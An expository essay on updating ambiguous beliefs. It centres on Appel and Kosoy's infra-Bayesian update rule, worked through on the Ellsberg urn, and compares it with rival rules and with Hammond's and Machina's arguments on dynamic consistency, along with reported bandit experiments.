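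If every update is defined, the order of the news therefore does not matter, although it can under maximum-likelihood updating. If the infra-Bayesian agent switches from g to another plan g′ after learning E, the two updates still combine into one. The combined update uses g for states outside E and g′ for states in E that the second announcement excludes.

Appel and Kosoy also define the update for news that does not exclude any state for certain. Let L(s) be the probability that the agent would receive the news in state s. In place of "f on E, g off E", the agent evaluates an act that pays

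L(s) × f(s) + (1 − L(s)) × g(s)

in each state s. The remaining steps do not change. When L is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, this is the ordinary update.

For example, suppose an announcer always says "not yellow" when the ball is black or red, but also says it by mistake a quarter of the time when the ball is yellow. A yellow ball pays 1 under either plan. Before the announcement, the red plan was worth 2/3 and the black plan 7/12. An act that pays 0 after the announcement and the planned payoff otherwise has an expected payoff of 3/4 if the ball is yellow, so it was worth 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. An act that always pays 1 was worth 1, so P is 1 − 3/16 = 13/16. After the announcement, the red bet is worth 23/39 and the black bet 19/39, so the agent still bets on red. Both values include the chance that the announcement is mistaken and the ball is yellow.

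### Weighing several hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent can assign probabilities to its hypotheses even when it has no probabilities for some of what each hypothesis leaves open. If hypothesis i has probability w_i and infradistribution h_i, the value of an act f is the average of the h_i(f), weighted by the w_i. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture and contrast it with a Knightian mixture, in which the agent combines the hypotheses' sets without weights and takes the worst case over all of them.

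Appel and Kosoy's theorem on classical mixtures says that the updated value of f is

h_E(f) = (the sum over i of w_i × P_i × h_i,E(f)) / (the sum over i of w_i × P_i),

where h_i,E is the result of updating hypothesis i by itself and P_i is the amount at stake in E under that hypothesis. This has the same form as Bayes' rule for hypotheses, with P_i in place of the probability that hypothesis i gave the news.

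The proof follows from rearranging the definition of the update:

h_i(f on E, g off E) = h_i(0 on E, g off E) + P_i × h_i,E(f).

Averaging over the hypotheses gives the value of the combined act under the mixture. Subtracting the combined act's value for f = 0 removes the first term on the right. Dividing by the amount at stake under the whole mixture, the sum of w_i × P_i, gives the theorem.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to facing the ambiguous urn and 1/2 to facing an urn with exactly 40 balls of each colour. After "not yellow", the amount at stake under the known urn is 2/3, whatever yellow pays. Under the ambiguous urn, it is 7/12 if yellow pays 0 and 3/4 if yellow pays 1. The weight on the ambiguous urn therefore falls to 7/15 if yellow pays 0 and rises to 9/17 if yellow pays 1. As it had planned beforehand, the agent bets on black in the first case, where that bet is worth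 8/15, and on red in the second, where that bet is worth 9/17.

The new weights combine how well each hypothesis predicted the news with how much the agent's choice matters under that hypothesis. The payoff on yellow can therefore affect them, which would be impossible if they reflected only a judgement about which urn is in front of the agent.

A hypothesis with nothing at stake in E gets no weight after the update. Suppose the agent starts with equal weight on two hypotheses. Under the first, E has probability 0.1, and a bet wins with probability 0.8 given E. Under the second, E can have any probability from 0 to 1/2, and the bet wins with probability 0.2 given E. If the plan pays 0 off E, the second hypothesis has nothing at stake, so the agent values the bet at 0.8 after E. If the plan pays 1 off E, the first hypothesis has 0.1 at stake and the second has 0.5, so the second gets five-sixths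 of the weight and the agent values the bet at 0.3.

This behaviour has a practical advantage. When an agent's actions make no difference under one of its many hypotheses, the agent can still base its choices on the others. However, the second hypothesis in the example dropped out because its worst case for the original plan was one in which E never happened, not because it predicted E badly.

The theorem also shows where an infra-Bayesian agent learns. Suppose the earlier agent, which allows a coin any chance of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, plans to bet on the eleventh toss if the first ten all land heads, and receives 0 otherwise. Before the tosses, the worst case for either bet is a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads, which hardly ever lands heads ten times in a row and makes tails the better bet. After ten heads in a row, the agent values a bet on tails at 0.9 and a bet on heads at 0.1.

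Any dynamically consistent rule must also keep the bet on tails, because the agent strictly preferred that plan. As under prior-by-prior updating, the problem is that the agent has put all the possible coins into one set, without probabilities. If it instead treats a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and one with a 0.9 chance as separate hypotheses, each with probability 1/2, the amounts at stake are the probabilities of the run, 0.1^10 and 0.9^10, so almost all the weight moves to the second coin. The agent can learn from evidence if it gives probabilities to different hypotheses, but it may not learn about matters that each hypothesis leaves open.

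### Earlier versions of the rule

Kosoy has said that the correct update rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper, which represents beliefs as rankings of acts instead of as a-measures. Kosoy sees the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as combining ambiguous beliefs with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Kosoy has also questioned whether that work needed a good update rule, since good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

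The comparison with Gilboa and Schmeidler holds for the formula. If their rule fixes the payoffs off E at g, it ranks acts the same way as the infra-Bayesian update with g. When yellow pays 1, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the same calculation as an agent following their pessimistic rule, which fixes the best prize off E. When yellow pays 0, its calculation matches their optimistic rule, which fixes the worst prize off E.

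But each of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules uses the same off-event payoffs for every problem, so an agent that follows either of these two rules reverses one of its plans. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps both plans because it changes g when its plan has a different payoff on yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff write that their own rules differ most sharply from earlier ones, such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, because theirs depend on earlier choices. The infra-Bayesian update differs from that earlier work in the same way.

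The Machina-Schmeidler rule is the closer precedent. Hanany and Klibanoff write its updated value as V(f on E, g off E), where g is the plan the agent chose beforehand. This is the infra-Bayesian formula before normalisation. Machina first proposed such a rule for lotteries with known probabilities, and he and Schmeidler later adapted it to acts.

The version of the rule in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (Machina and Schmeidler, 1992) did not settle the problem of ambiguity because it is for agents that have a single probability distribution over the states, though they may not maximise expected utility. For these agents, the rule satisfies both dynamic consistency and closure. It amounts to applying Bayes' rule to the distribution while also changing the agent's attitude to risk. But an agent with a single distribution over the colours cannot have the Ellsberg preferences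 that make the urn difficult.

Closure is hard to keep once the class includes preferences that are sensitive to ambiguity. Hanany and Klibanoff cite a result by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, who showed that the rule fails closure for any class that includes such preferences and satisfies essentially all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle. One of those axioms requires the ranking of two bets to stay the same when the size of the prize changes. Maxmin preferences satisfy it, but variational preferences can violate it. Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant found a class that allows ambiguity aversion and is closed under the rule. In this class, the value of an act is quadratic in probabilities.

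Infradistributions are another such class. Replacing f with "f on E, g off E" preserves concavity and monotonicity, and the normalisation restores the values 0 and 1 for the acts 0 and 1, so updating an infradistribution produces another infradistribution whenever P is positive. Epstein and Le Breton's result does not exclude this, because infradistributions include variational preferences and so do not all satisfy the axiom about the size of the prize. Appel and Kosoy recover closure by starting from a class wider than maxmin preferences.

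Hanany and Klibanoff raise a further objection to the Machina-Schmeidler rule when discussing another model of ambiguity aversion, which separates an agent's beliefs from its attitude to ambiguity. They point out that the rule cannot be described as updating the beliefs, the attitude, or both. The objection also has force against the infra-Bayesian version. The constants in an updated infradistribution record payoffs that the agent expected under its plan, so they may be of no use to an agent with the same priors and evidence but a different plan.

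## Why conditioning a set of priors yields something else, and what that costs

The infra-Bayesian update turned the urn's set of priors into a single distribution when yellow paid 0 or 1. If yellow pays 1/2 instead, the update produces a belief that no set of distributions can represent.

### A payoff of 1/2 on yellow

Suppose yellow pays 1/2. The priors give black a probability of 1/3 and red a probability of a, between 1/4 and 5/12. After learning "not yellow", the agent removes each prior's weight on yellow and records yellow's contribution to the expected payoff as a constant. The constant is 5/24 for the prior with a = 1/4 and 1/8 for the prior with a = 5/12. Subtracting the smaller constant from both leaves 1/12 and 0.

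Beforehand, an act that pays 1 on both black and red was worth 19/24, and one that pays 0 on both was worth 1/8. The amount at stake, P, is the difference, 2/3. Dividing by P gives two a-measures.

| Original prior | Weight on black | Weight on red | Total weight | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| a = 5/12 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 9/8 | 0 |

An act that pays x on black and y on red is now worth the smaller of

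x/2 + 3y/8 + 1/8 and x/2 + 5y/8.

A sure payoff of 1/2 therefore has a value of 9/16. Under maxmin expected utility, the value of a sure payoff is the payoff itself, because every prior sums to 1. The same is true of variational preferences, because their lowest penalty is 0. So the updated functional is neither maxmin nor variational.

The number 9/16 could still be a harmless effect of the scale, since different functionals can rank acts the same way. It is harmless if the agent starts with the rectangular version of the urn's set, which combines every probability of "not yellow" with every posterior. A sure 1/2 is again worth 9/16 after the update, but the agent ranks acts exactly as it would under prior-by-prior updating, because the value of an act before the announcement depends on its payoffs on black and red only through its worst posterior expectation.

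With the original set, the ranking no longer has the maxmin form. Consider acts that pay more on black than on red. If red pays less than 1/2, the second a-measure is the worst case, and the agent would give up 5/4 units of payoff on black for one more unit on red. If red pays more than 1/2, the first is the worst case, and the agent would give up only 3/4 of a unit. A maxmin agent would trade at a single rate for all these acts, because the posterior with the lowest probability of black is the worst one for each of them.

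Variational preferences do not fit either. An act that pays 0.6 on black and 0.2 on red is worth 0.425, and so is one that pays 0.5 on black and 0.28 on red. If we add 0.4 to every payoff, the first act is worth 0.85 and the second 0.83. A variational agent would still be indifferent between them, because adding a constant to every payoff raises the value it assigns to each act by that constant.

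The ranking changes because the extra 0.4 raises the payoff on red from below the payoff on yellow to above it. The worst urn for the agent has many red balls when red pays less than yellow, and few when red pays more. The agent still compares red with yellow after learning that the ball is not yellow.

### What the total weights and constants record

Bayes' rule divides each prior's weights on the event E by that prior's own probability of E, so every posterior sums to 1. The infra-Bayesian update divides the weights of all the priors by the same number P, so each a-measure has total weight p(E)/P, where p(E) is the probability its prior gave to E. Priors that gave E a higher probability therefore end up with more weight. In the example, the priors give "not yellow" probabilities of 7/12 and 3/4, and dividing these by P = 2/3 gives total weights of 7/8 and 9/8.

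The constants differ because outcomes outside E usually contribute different amounts to the agent's expected payoff under priors that assign E different probabilities. For example, when yellow pays 1/2, each prior's constant before normalisation is half the probability it assigns to yellow.

If all the priors agree on the probability of E and the expected payoff of the plan off E, their constants are equal and the subtraction removes them. P then equals the common probability of E, and the result is prior-by-prior updating. For example, every prior gives black a probability of 1/3, so if the agent learned "not black" instead, the update would leave a crisp belief, with the probability of red ranging from 3/8 to 5/8, regardless of the plan's payoff on black.

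Sometimes the priors agree only on the probability of E. In the earlier dilation example, the agent learns whether a fair coin and a ball from the urn "match". The message "match" has probability 1/2 under every prior, although the probability of black, t, ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 1 on heads and plans to keep it after either message. The plan's expected payoff from the "no match" branch is (1 − t)/2, which differs between priors.

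After "match", the update gives heads a weight of t and tails a weight of 1 − t, with a constant of 0.6 − t. The weights always sum to 1, so this is a variational preference, with the constants as penalties. The bet on heads is worth t + 0.6 − t = 0.6 and a sure 0.45 is worth 0.45, so the agent keeps the bet. An agent that updated prior by prior would value the bet at only 0.4 and exchange it for the sure 0.45.

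Two choices of g preserve a simple form even when the priors disagree about the probability of E. If g pays 0 everywhere off E, all the constants are 0, and the updated value is

h_E(f) = (the minimum over p of the sum of p(s) × f(s) over s in E) / (the minimum of p(E)).

Doubling all the payoffs then doubles the value, as under maxmin expected utility, but adding a constant can still change the ranking. Kovach's example used the priors (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) over red, blue and yellow. Suppose the agent learns "not yellow", with g = 0, and holds an act that pays more on blue than on red. For one more unit on blue, the agent would give up 1/3 of a unit on red if red pays less than a fifth of what blue pays, and 3 units if red pays more than that. With a set of priors, the rate would again be the same for all such acts.

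If g pays 1 everywhere off E, the total weight of each a-measure and its constant sum to 1. The updated value is then

h_E(f) = 1 − (the maximum over p of the sum of p(s) × (1 − f(s)) over s in E) / (the maximum of p(E)).

Here 1 − f(s) is the payoff's shortfall from the best one, and halving every shortfall halves the distance between the act's value and 1. Appel and Kosoy consider g = 1 more sensible than g = 0 for an agent that does not care what happens off E, because the priors that made E likely tend to determine its choices when g = 1, while the priors that made E unlikely tend to determine them when g = 0.

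The result is crisp if both simple forms hold, so that every a-measure that can be the worst for some act has total weight 1 and constant 0. This happened in the urn example when yellow paid 0 or 1, because one of the two a-measures was never strictly the worst. It also happens with any rectangular set when g is 0 or 1 everywhere off E.

### Why no set of posteriors can preserve the whole ranking

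The infra-Bayesian update preserves the ranking of all acts that agree with the plan off E. Hanany and Klibanoff prove, using the same urn, that a maxmin agent cannot in general do the same. The proof assumes only that the agent has maxmin preferences with the same utilities before and after the news, and that its updated distributions give yellow probability 0. It therefore applies whether or not the updated set comes from Bayes' rule.

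Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent can choose any nonnegative payoffs on black and red, as long as four times the black payoff plus three times the red payoff is at most 29. Payoffs can exceed 1 here, but dividing them all by 8 would not change a maxmin ranking. The agent plans to receive 5 on black and 3 on red, which is one of its best options.

Suppose the updated preference comes from a set of distributions in which the lowest probability of black is β. The plan must remain at least as good as receiving 17/4 on black and 4 on red, which requires β ≥ 4/7, and at least as good as receiving 23/4 on black and 2 on red, which requires β ≤ 4/7. So β is exactly 4/7, and it determines the updated value of every act that pays more on black than on red.

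| Payoff on black | Payoff on red | Value beforehand | Value afterwards, with β = 4/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 17/6 | 29/7 |
| 17/4 | 4 | 17/6 | 29/7 |
| 23/4 | 2 | 17/6 | 29/7 |
| 4 | 3 | 5/2 | 25/7 |
| 27/4 | 0 | 5/2 | 27/7 |

The agent was indifferent between the last two acts but now prefers the last one. The updated set therefore cannot preserve the ranking of all feasible acts that agree with the plan outside E.

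The contradiction arises because the rate of exchange between red and black changes. In the first four acts, red pays more than yellow, and one unit on red is worth 3/4 of a unit on black. In the last act, red pays less than yellow, and before the update one unit on red was worth 5/4 of a unit on black. The original preference has a kink where red and yellow pay the same. After the update on "not yellow", a set of distributions over black and red can produce a kink only where black and red pay the same. An infradistribution can keep the kink where red's payoff equals yellow's old payoff.

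Hanany and Klibanoff prove the same impossibility for two other requirements. One compares the plan with every act that agrees with it off E, even acts the agent could not have chosen. For example, an act that pays 31/4 on black and 0 on red was exactly as good as the plan beforehand, but with β = 4/7 it is worth 31/7 afterwards, more than the plan's 29/7.

The other requirement is that updating must not weaken a strict preference for the plan to indifference. Suppose yellow still pays 1, and the agent can choose 1 on black and 2 on red, 3 on black and 0 on red, or any mixture of the two. The best plan is the even mixture, which pays 2 on black and 1 on red. An updated set must have β = 1/2 to keep this plan optimal, but then the agent is indifferent between the plan and a sure 3/2, which is also feasible and was strictly worse before updating.

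The infra-Bayesian update satisfies all three requirements whenever P is positive, because the updated value is an increasing affine function of the value before the update. In the last example, we divide the payoffs by 3 to bring them between 0 and 1. After "not yellow", the plan is worth 26/46, the sure payoff 25/46, and each of the two original options 24/46, so the agent still strictly prefers its plan. These values come from a belief outside the maxmin class.

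How much this advantage matters depends on why one wants dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that an agent can reverse only a plan it actually chose, and that the arguments that inconsistent agents end up with dominated outcomes also concern only the chosen plan. On this view, the ranking of rejected plans has no practical importance. It would matter, though, to an agent that later lost access to its best option and had to fall back on another it had ranked beforehand.

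Sets of posteriors can satisfy the intermediate requirement that plans that tied for best remain tied. Suppose yellow pays 0 and the menu contains a bet on black, a bet on red, and a hedge that pays 4/7 on either colour. Before the announcement, the hedge and the bet on black are each worth 1/3. If the agent chooses the hedge, it can keep every posterior under the weak consistency axiom, but the bet on black is then worth only 4/9, less than the hedge's 4/7. To keep the tie, the agent must adopt the single distribution that gives black 4/7 and red 3/7. The infra-Bayesian update produces the same belief when yellow pays 0.

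### Which class should an updated belief belong to?

*Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Gumen and Savochkin, 2012) shows how hard closure is to achieve. In the paper's terms, preferences are dynamically stable if they combine dynamic consistency with closure. Maxmin preferences as a class are not dynamically stable, and any stable subset of them contains only expected-utility preferences. Within the variational class, dynamic stability singles out multiplier preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keep chosen plans and return maxmin preferences, so dynamic stability must require more consistency than keeping the chosen plan.

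The infra-Bayesian update agrees with this result for multiplier preferences. It ranks acts exactly as if the agent had applied Bayes' rule to its reference distribution, although the normalised values can differ.

For those who want updated preferences to stay within a familiar class, the most attractive example may be an updating rule for smooth ambiguity preferences. An agent with such preferences assigns a weight to each distribution, calculates an act's expected utility under each one, applies a concave function φ to each expected utility, and takes the weighted average. The more concave φ is, the more the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility depends on which distribution is correct. The weights express the agent's beliefs, and φ expresses its attitude to ambiguity.

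The smooth rule in Hanany and Klibanoff leaves φ unchanged and updates only the weights. It multiplies the weight that Bayes' rule would give each distribution by a factor that depends on the plan, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For each distribution, the factor is the slope of φ at the plan's expected utility before the news, divided by the slope at its expected utility given E. Distributions under which the plan has higher expected utility after the news than before therefore gain weight.

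In the example, black has probability 1/3, and red has probability 2/9 or 4/9, with equal weight on each case and φ(x) = −e^(−x). After "not yellow", Bayes' rule gives the distribution with fewer red balls a weight of about 0.417. The smooth rule gives it 0.459 if yellow pays 0 and the agent planned to bet on black, and 0.376 if yellow pays 1 and the agent planned to bet on red. In both cases the agent keeps its plan. The smooth rule gives the same result whatever order several pieces of news arrive in, and it is the only dynamically consistent rule among those that reweight Bayes' rule in this way.

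If φ is strictly concave, the smooth rule also keeps strict preferences for the plan strict. But Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule that keeps preferences in the smooth class can always preserve the full ranking of feasible acts that agree with the plan off E. The smooth rule depends on the plan, and this is hard to avoid, since Savochkin and colleagues find that smooth preferences can combine dynamic consistency with consequentialism in fewer situations than one might hope.

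Hanany and Klibanoff argued for closure partly on the grounds that axioms should not lose their appeal when new information arrives. The axiom that fails after the infra-Bayesian update is certainty-independence, which is appealing because a constant payoff cannot offset any uncertainty.

After "not yellow", however, a payoff that is the same on black and red is constant only if the agent ignores yellow, and the infra-Bayesian agent still evaluates a plan in which yellow pays 1/2. Raising the payoffs on black and red together can change how well they offset the agent's uncertainty about the number of yellow balls. The agent's original preferences, over acts that also specify a payoff on yellow, still satisfy certainty-independence, which fails only for acts restricted to black and red.

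I find this a good reply for anyone who accepts that the payoff on yellow still counts.

Someone who thinks yellow no longer matters after the announcement will regard a sure payoff on black and red as certain, and will see the axiom's failure as a defect.

Closure is also easier to achieve in a larger class of preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff study consistent rules for essentially all continuous, monotone and uncertainty-averse preferences. The Machina-Schmeidler rule satisfies closure in a class that wide, because fixing the payoffs off E preserves all three properties. Closure for infradistributions is therefore a weaker result than closure for maxmin preferences would be. It guarantees that the agent can apply the same update again after further news and combine the result with other hypotheses, but the updated belief is not as easy for an economist to interpret as a range of probabilities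 for red.

### What the agent must know and store

The agent needs to know g to apply the update, but g can be hard to know when the agent meets an option it did not foresee. For example, the earlier agent planned to keep its bet on heads whether the message was "match" or "no match". Suppose that after either message, someone unexpectedly offers it a sure 0.55 for the bet.

After "match", the agent values the bet at 0.6 and refuses to sell it for 0.55. By symmetry, it also refuses after "no match". Before the message, keeping the bet in both cases was worth only 0.5 and selling it in both was worth 0.55, so the agent would have planned to sell if it had foreseen the offer. With a sure 0.55 as g, the agent would value the bet at 0.4 after either message and accept the offer.

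The update doesn't violate dynamic consistency, which applies only to plans that were best among the options the agent considered. But to respond well to the unexpected offer, the agent must work out whether it would have received the same offer after the other message, and revise g accordingly. An agent that updated prior by prior would accept the offer without having to consider this.

Storing the constants takes comparatively little memory, since each a-measure needs only one extra number. Calculating them may take a lot of computation, because in a problem with many steps the agent must estimate, under each of its measures, what its plan would have earned on every branch that an observation excludes.

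Mixtures can also take a lot of memory. When an agent assigns probabilities to several hypotheses and stores the mixture as a single set, each corner of that set comes from choosing one corner from every hypothesis. Ten hypotheses with two corners each can therefore require up to 1,024 corners. The agent can avoid this by storing the hypotheses separately and averaging their values.

### The first working agent

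Aryal and colleagues implemented the update for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Their agent considers a finite list of policies, some of which choose actions at random. In each round, it calculates every policy's worst-case value, follows the best policy and updates its a-measures on the result. Most of the tests are bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, that give rewards at unknown rates.

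The first test checked that the agent reduces to a Bayesian one when it has a single a-measure. In four two-armed bandits with the same random seeds, the two agents made identical choices and had identical losses. This test is useful for checking the code, but it cannot show whether the off-history term helps, because the constant never affects the ranking when there is only one a-measure.

In the second test, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change within these ranges every round, through an unknown process. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. This choice can lose at most 0.3 per round relative to the better arm, whereas always choosing the first arm can lose 0.5. Aryal and colleagues compared the agent with Bayesian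 agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent learned nothing, because past rewards gave no information about the next round.

The third test was a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contained $1, and an opaque box contained $10 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It correctly took only the opaque box when the accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. It did not update its beliefs during this test.

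In the last test, the agent had to learn which of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which did so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but left the probability that the world was risky unspecified. The results below include Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost relative to the best policy for the true world.

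| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent that sometimes explored by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs did little better with the wrong prior, and its catastrophe rate was 64.5%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this failure without needing an accurate estimate of the risk, but its caution meant it earned less reward when nearly all the worlds were safe. It learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided that arm. The other arm behaved the same way in safe and risky worlds, so the agent could not learn from later observations that its caution was unnecessary.

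This experiment does not isolate the effect of the update rule either, because Aryal and colleagues compared their agent only with Bayesian ones. An agent that applied Bayes' rule separately to the safe and risky hypotheses, then judged each arm by the worse of the two, should also avoid the better-paying arm, because that arm is terrible under the risky hypothesis. The advantage over the misinformed Bayesian therefore seems to come from worst-case evaluation, which the prior-by-prior agent also uses. Testing the off-history term would require a problem like the urn, where the two rules lead to different choices. Aryal and colleagues suggest multi-step decisions for future work.

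### Learning without conditioning

Kosoy doubts that infra-Bayesianism needed a good update rule, and also considers it unsettled how general the theory's beliefs need to be. Some parts of the research programme seem to work better with a-measures that have constants, while the work on learning points to a class even narrower than sets of distributions.

Kosoy's later work concentrates on learning algorithms. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a bandit problem in which each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions over outcomes. In every round, the agent plays an arm, and an adversary then chooses a distribution from that arm's set. The agent's regret is the difference between the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets and the reward it received. The algorithm chooses arms by optimistic estimates of their value, so each choice either yields a high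 reward or provides information that corrects the estimate.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an efficient algorithm for a special case. There, unknown linear equations connect the chosen arm to the average outcome, and the adversary can choose any distribution whose average satisfies them. A simpler algorithm that they present as a warm-up shows how the agent can learn without conditioning its beliefs:

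1. The agent keeps a region of combinations of arms and average outcomes that it currently treats as possible. The region starts small.
2. If some arm has no possible average outcome in the region, the agent plays that arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the best worst-case reward over the region.
3. It plays the same arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the region, the agent enlarges the region to include it.

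The region leaves out outcomes the agent has not yet seen, so its worst-case estimates are optimistic. Over T rounds, the warm-up's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). The main algorithm runs in polynomial time and improves this to roughly the square root of T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

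The warm-up never applies Bayes' rule to a set of priors, and it needs neither g nor an off-history term, partly because of the problem's structure. Under any one hypothesis, the adversary can make a new choice from the same set each time the agent plays an arm, whatever happened before. The resulting set of distributions over histories is rectangular, so the agent can plan for the worst case in each round without reversing an earlier plan. Past rewards add the same amount to every remaining option. The agent still has to learn which hypothesis is true, but it can do so by revising its region of possible outcomes.

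These results support Kosoy's doubt about the update rule when the adversary has a new choice in every round. They do not cover problems like the urn, where one unknown composition determines both the chance of reaching a branch and the payoffs the agent can expect there.

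## Should payoffs on branches that did not happen count?

Suppose two people hold the same beliefs about the urn with 120 balls, learn that the ball is not yellow, and can now bet on black or red. One of them also has a ticket that would have paid 1 on yellow. If both keep the plans they made before the draw, the one with the ticket, now worthless, bets on red and the other bets on black. The main disagreement over the update rules is whether it can be rational for the ticket to affect the bet.

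### Hammond's argument from decision trees

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, argues from behaviour in decision trees that it cannot. At some branch points of a tree the agent makes a choice. At others, a chance event with known probabilities or the unknown state of the world determines what comes next. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's way of behaving covers every finite tree.
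2. In a subtree, which is the part of a tree that remains after a given branch point, the agent behaves as it would if the subtree were the whole problem.
3. What the agent ends up choosing depends only on the acts that the tree makes available, not on how the tree arranges choices and events.

The sure-thing principle can be derived from a tree in which the agent first learns whether E has happened, then chooses between f and g if it has and receives h if it hasn't. The available acts are "f on E, h off E" and "g on E, h off E". By premise 3, the agent must choose as it would if it were offered those two acts at the start. If h is replaced with another act, the subtree after E stays the same, so by premise 2 the agent's choice there does too. Premise 3, applied to the new tree, then implies that the agent ranks the two new acts as it ranked the old ones, so its ranking doesn't depend on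 h.

A similar tree shows that removing an option the agent would not choose never changes its choice. Suppose the agent would choose a from a menu of a, b and c. Now suppose that at the first branch point it can either take c or move on to a choice between a and b. By premise 3 it still ends up with a, so by premise 2 it would also choose a from a menu of just a and b.

Replacing E with a chance event gives an argument for the independence axiom, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for known probabilities. Adding continuity gives expected utility, and further assumptions give subjective probabilities and Bayes' rule. In a later version, Hammond calls preferences prerational if an agent can follow them in every tree without causing consequences it could have predicted it would regret. Preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both the independence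 axiom and a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

Hammond calls premise 3 consequentialism. The literature on updating uses the same name for the requirement to ignore unrealised payoffs, which is closer to premise 2. An agent that updates prior by prior is consequentialist in the updating sense but not in Hammond's. When yellow pays 1, it bets on red if it must choose before the announcement and on black if it chooses afterwards, although the available acts are the same.

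Neither meaning is the ethical doctrine that an action's rightness depends only on its results. Someone who thinks that promises are binding regardless of the results can satisfy all three of Hammond's premises by counting a broken promise as a consequence.

An agent with the Ellsberg preferences has to give up at least one premise, and the rules differ in which one.

| Position | Covers every tree | Treats a subtree as the whole problem | Chooses the same acts however the tree is arranged |
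|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rectangular sets of priors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan-dependent updating, including the infra-Bayesian update | Yes | No | Yes |

Rectangular sets give up the first premise because a set that is rectangular for one sequence of news may not be rectangular for another.

### Machina's mother and McClennen's resolute chooser

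In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects premise 2. He argues that if an agent's preferences on one branch depend on what happens on others, treating the remaining subtree as the whole problem assumes away that dependence.

In Machina's example, a mother has a treat that she cannot divide between her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. This preference violates expected utility, under which a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as either outcome.

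The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. If she treated the present moment as the whole problem, she would have to agree, and the loser could make the same request after every toss. Machina thinks she should refuse, because Benjamin has already had his chance. On this view, a risk the agent has borne can still affect what the agent wants next, even if it did not materialise.

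The agent that plans to bet on red in the case where yellow pays 1 wants a 2/3 chance of winning that does not depend on the urn's composition. Part of that chance came from the possibility of drawing yellow. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it has already had that part of its chance, just as Benjamin has already had his.

A defender of Hammond can reply that the consequences of the mother's choice should include fairness. Giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is then a better outcome than giving it to her without one, a second toss adds nothing, and the mother no longer violates the sure-thing principle. This reply works less well for the urn, where the defender would have to claim that winning on red is worth more to someone who would also have won on yellow. If consequences can include facts of that kind, Hammond's premises rule out almost no behaviour.

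The comparison between the mother and the urn is also imperfect, because Benjamin had a claim to a fair chance and nobody in the urn problem does. The mother's case shows that past chances can matter, but not that they matter to someone who cares only about their own winnings.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends keeping to plans in a different way. McClennen's resolute chooser evaluates whole plans, adopts the best one, and carries it out because it adopted it, even if it would choose differently when facing the remaining problem afresh. Machina's agent does not need this resolve, because its later preferences already take account of the risks it has borne. The infra-Bayesian agent is more like Machina's. After "not yellow", its updated values rank the bet on red above the bet on black, so it already prefers to follow its plan.

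Hanany and Klibanoff credit Machina and McClennen with recognising that dynamically consistent updating must depend on more than the event. They also argue that no other kind of updating does better by the agent's original preferences, so an agent that had to adopt an update rule in advance would want a dynamically consistent one. This welfare argument assumes that the original preferences are still the right standard after the news arrives, which critics of plan-dependent updating deny.

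### The comparison with sunk costs

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), liken plan-dependent updating to honouring sunk costs, such as sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The person with the worthless yellow ticket has the same information and options as the person without one, but chooses differently.

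The two cases differ because the filmgoer knows that leaving would be better, while a dynamically consistent agent never sticks with an option that is worse under all its priors. If another option had a higher expected payoff given E under every prior, and every prior gave E a positive probability, putting that option into the plan would have raised the plan's expected payoff under every prior. The plan's worst case would also have been higher, so the agent would not have chosen the original plan. In the urn case, the ticket decides only between options that the priors rank differently.

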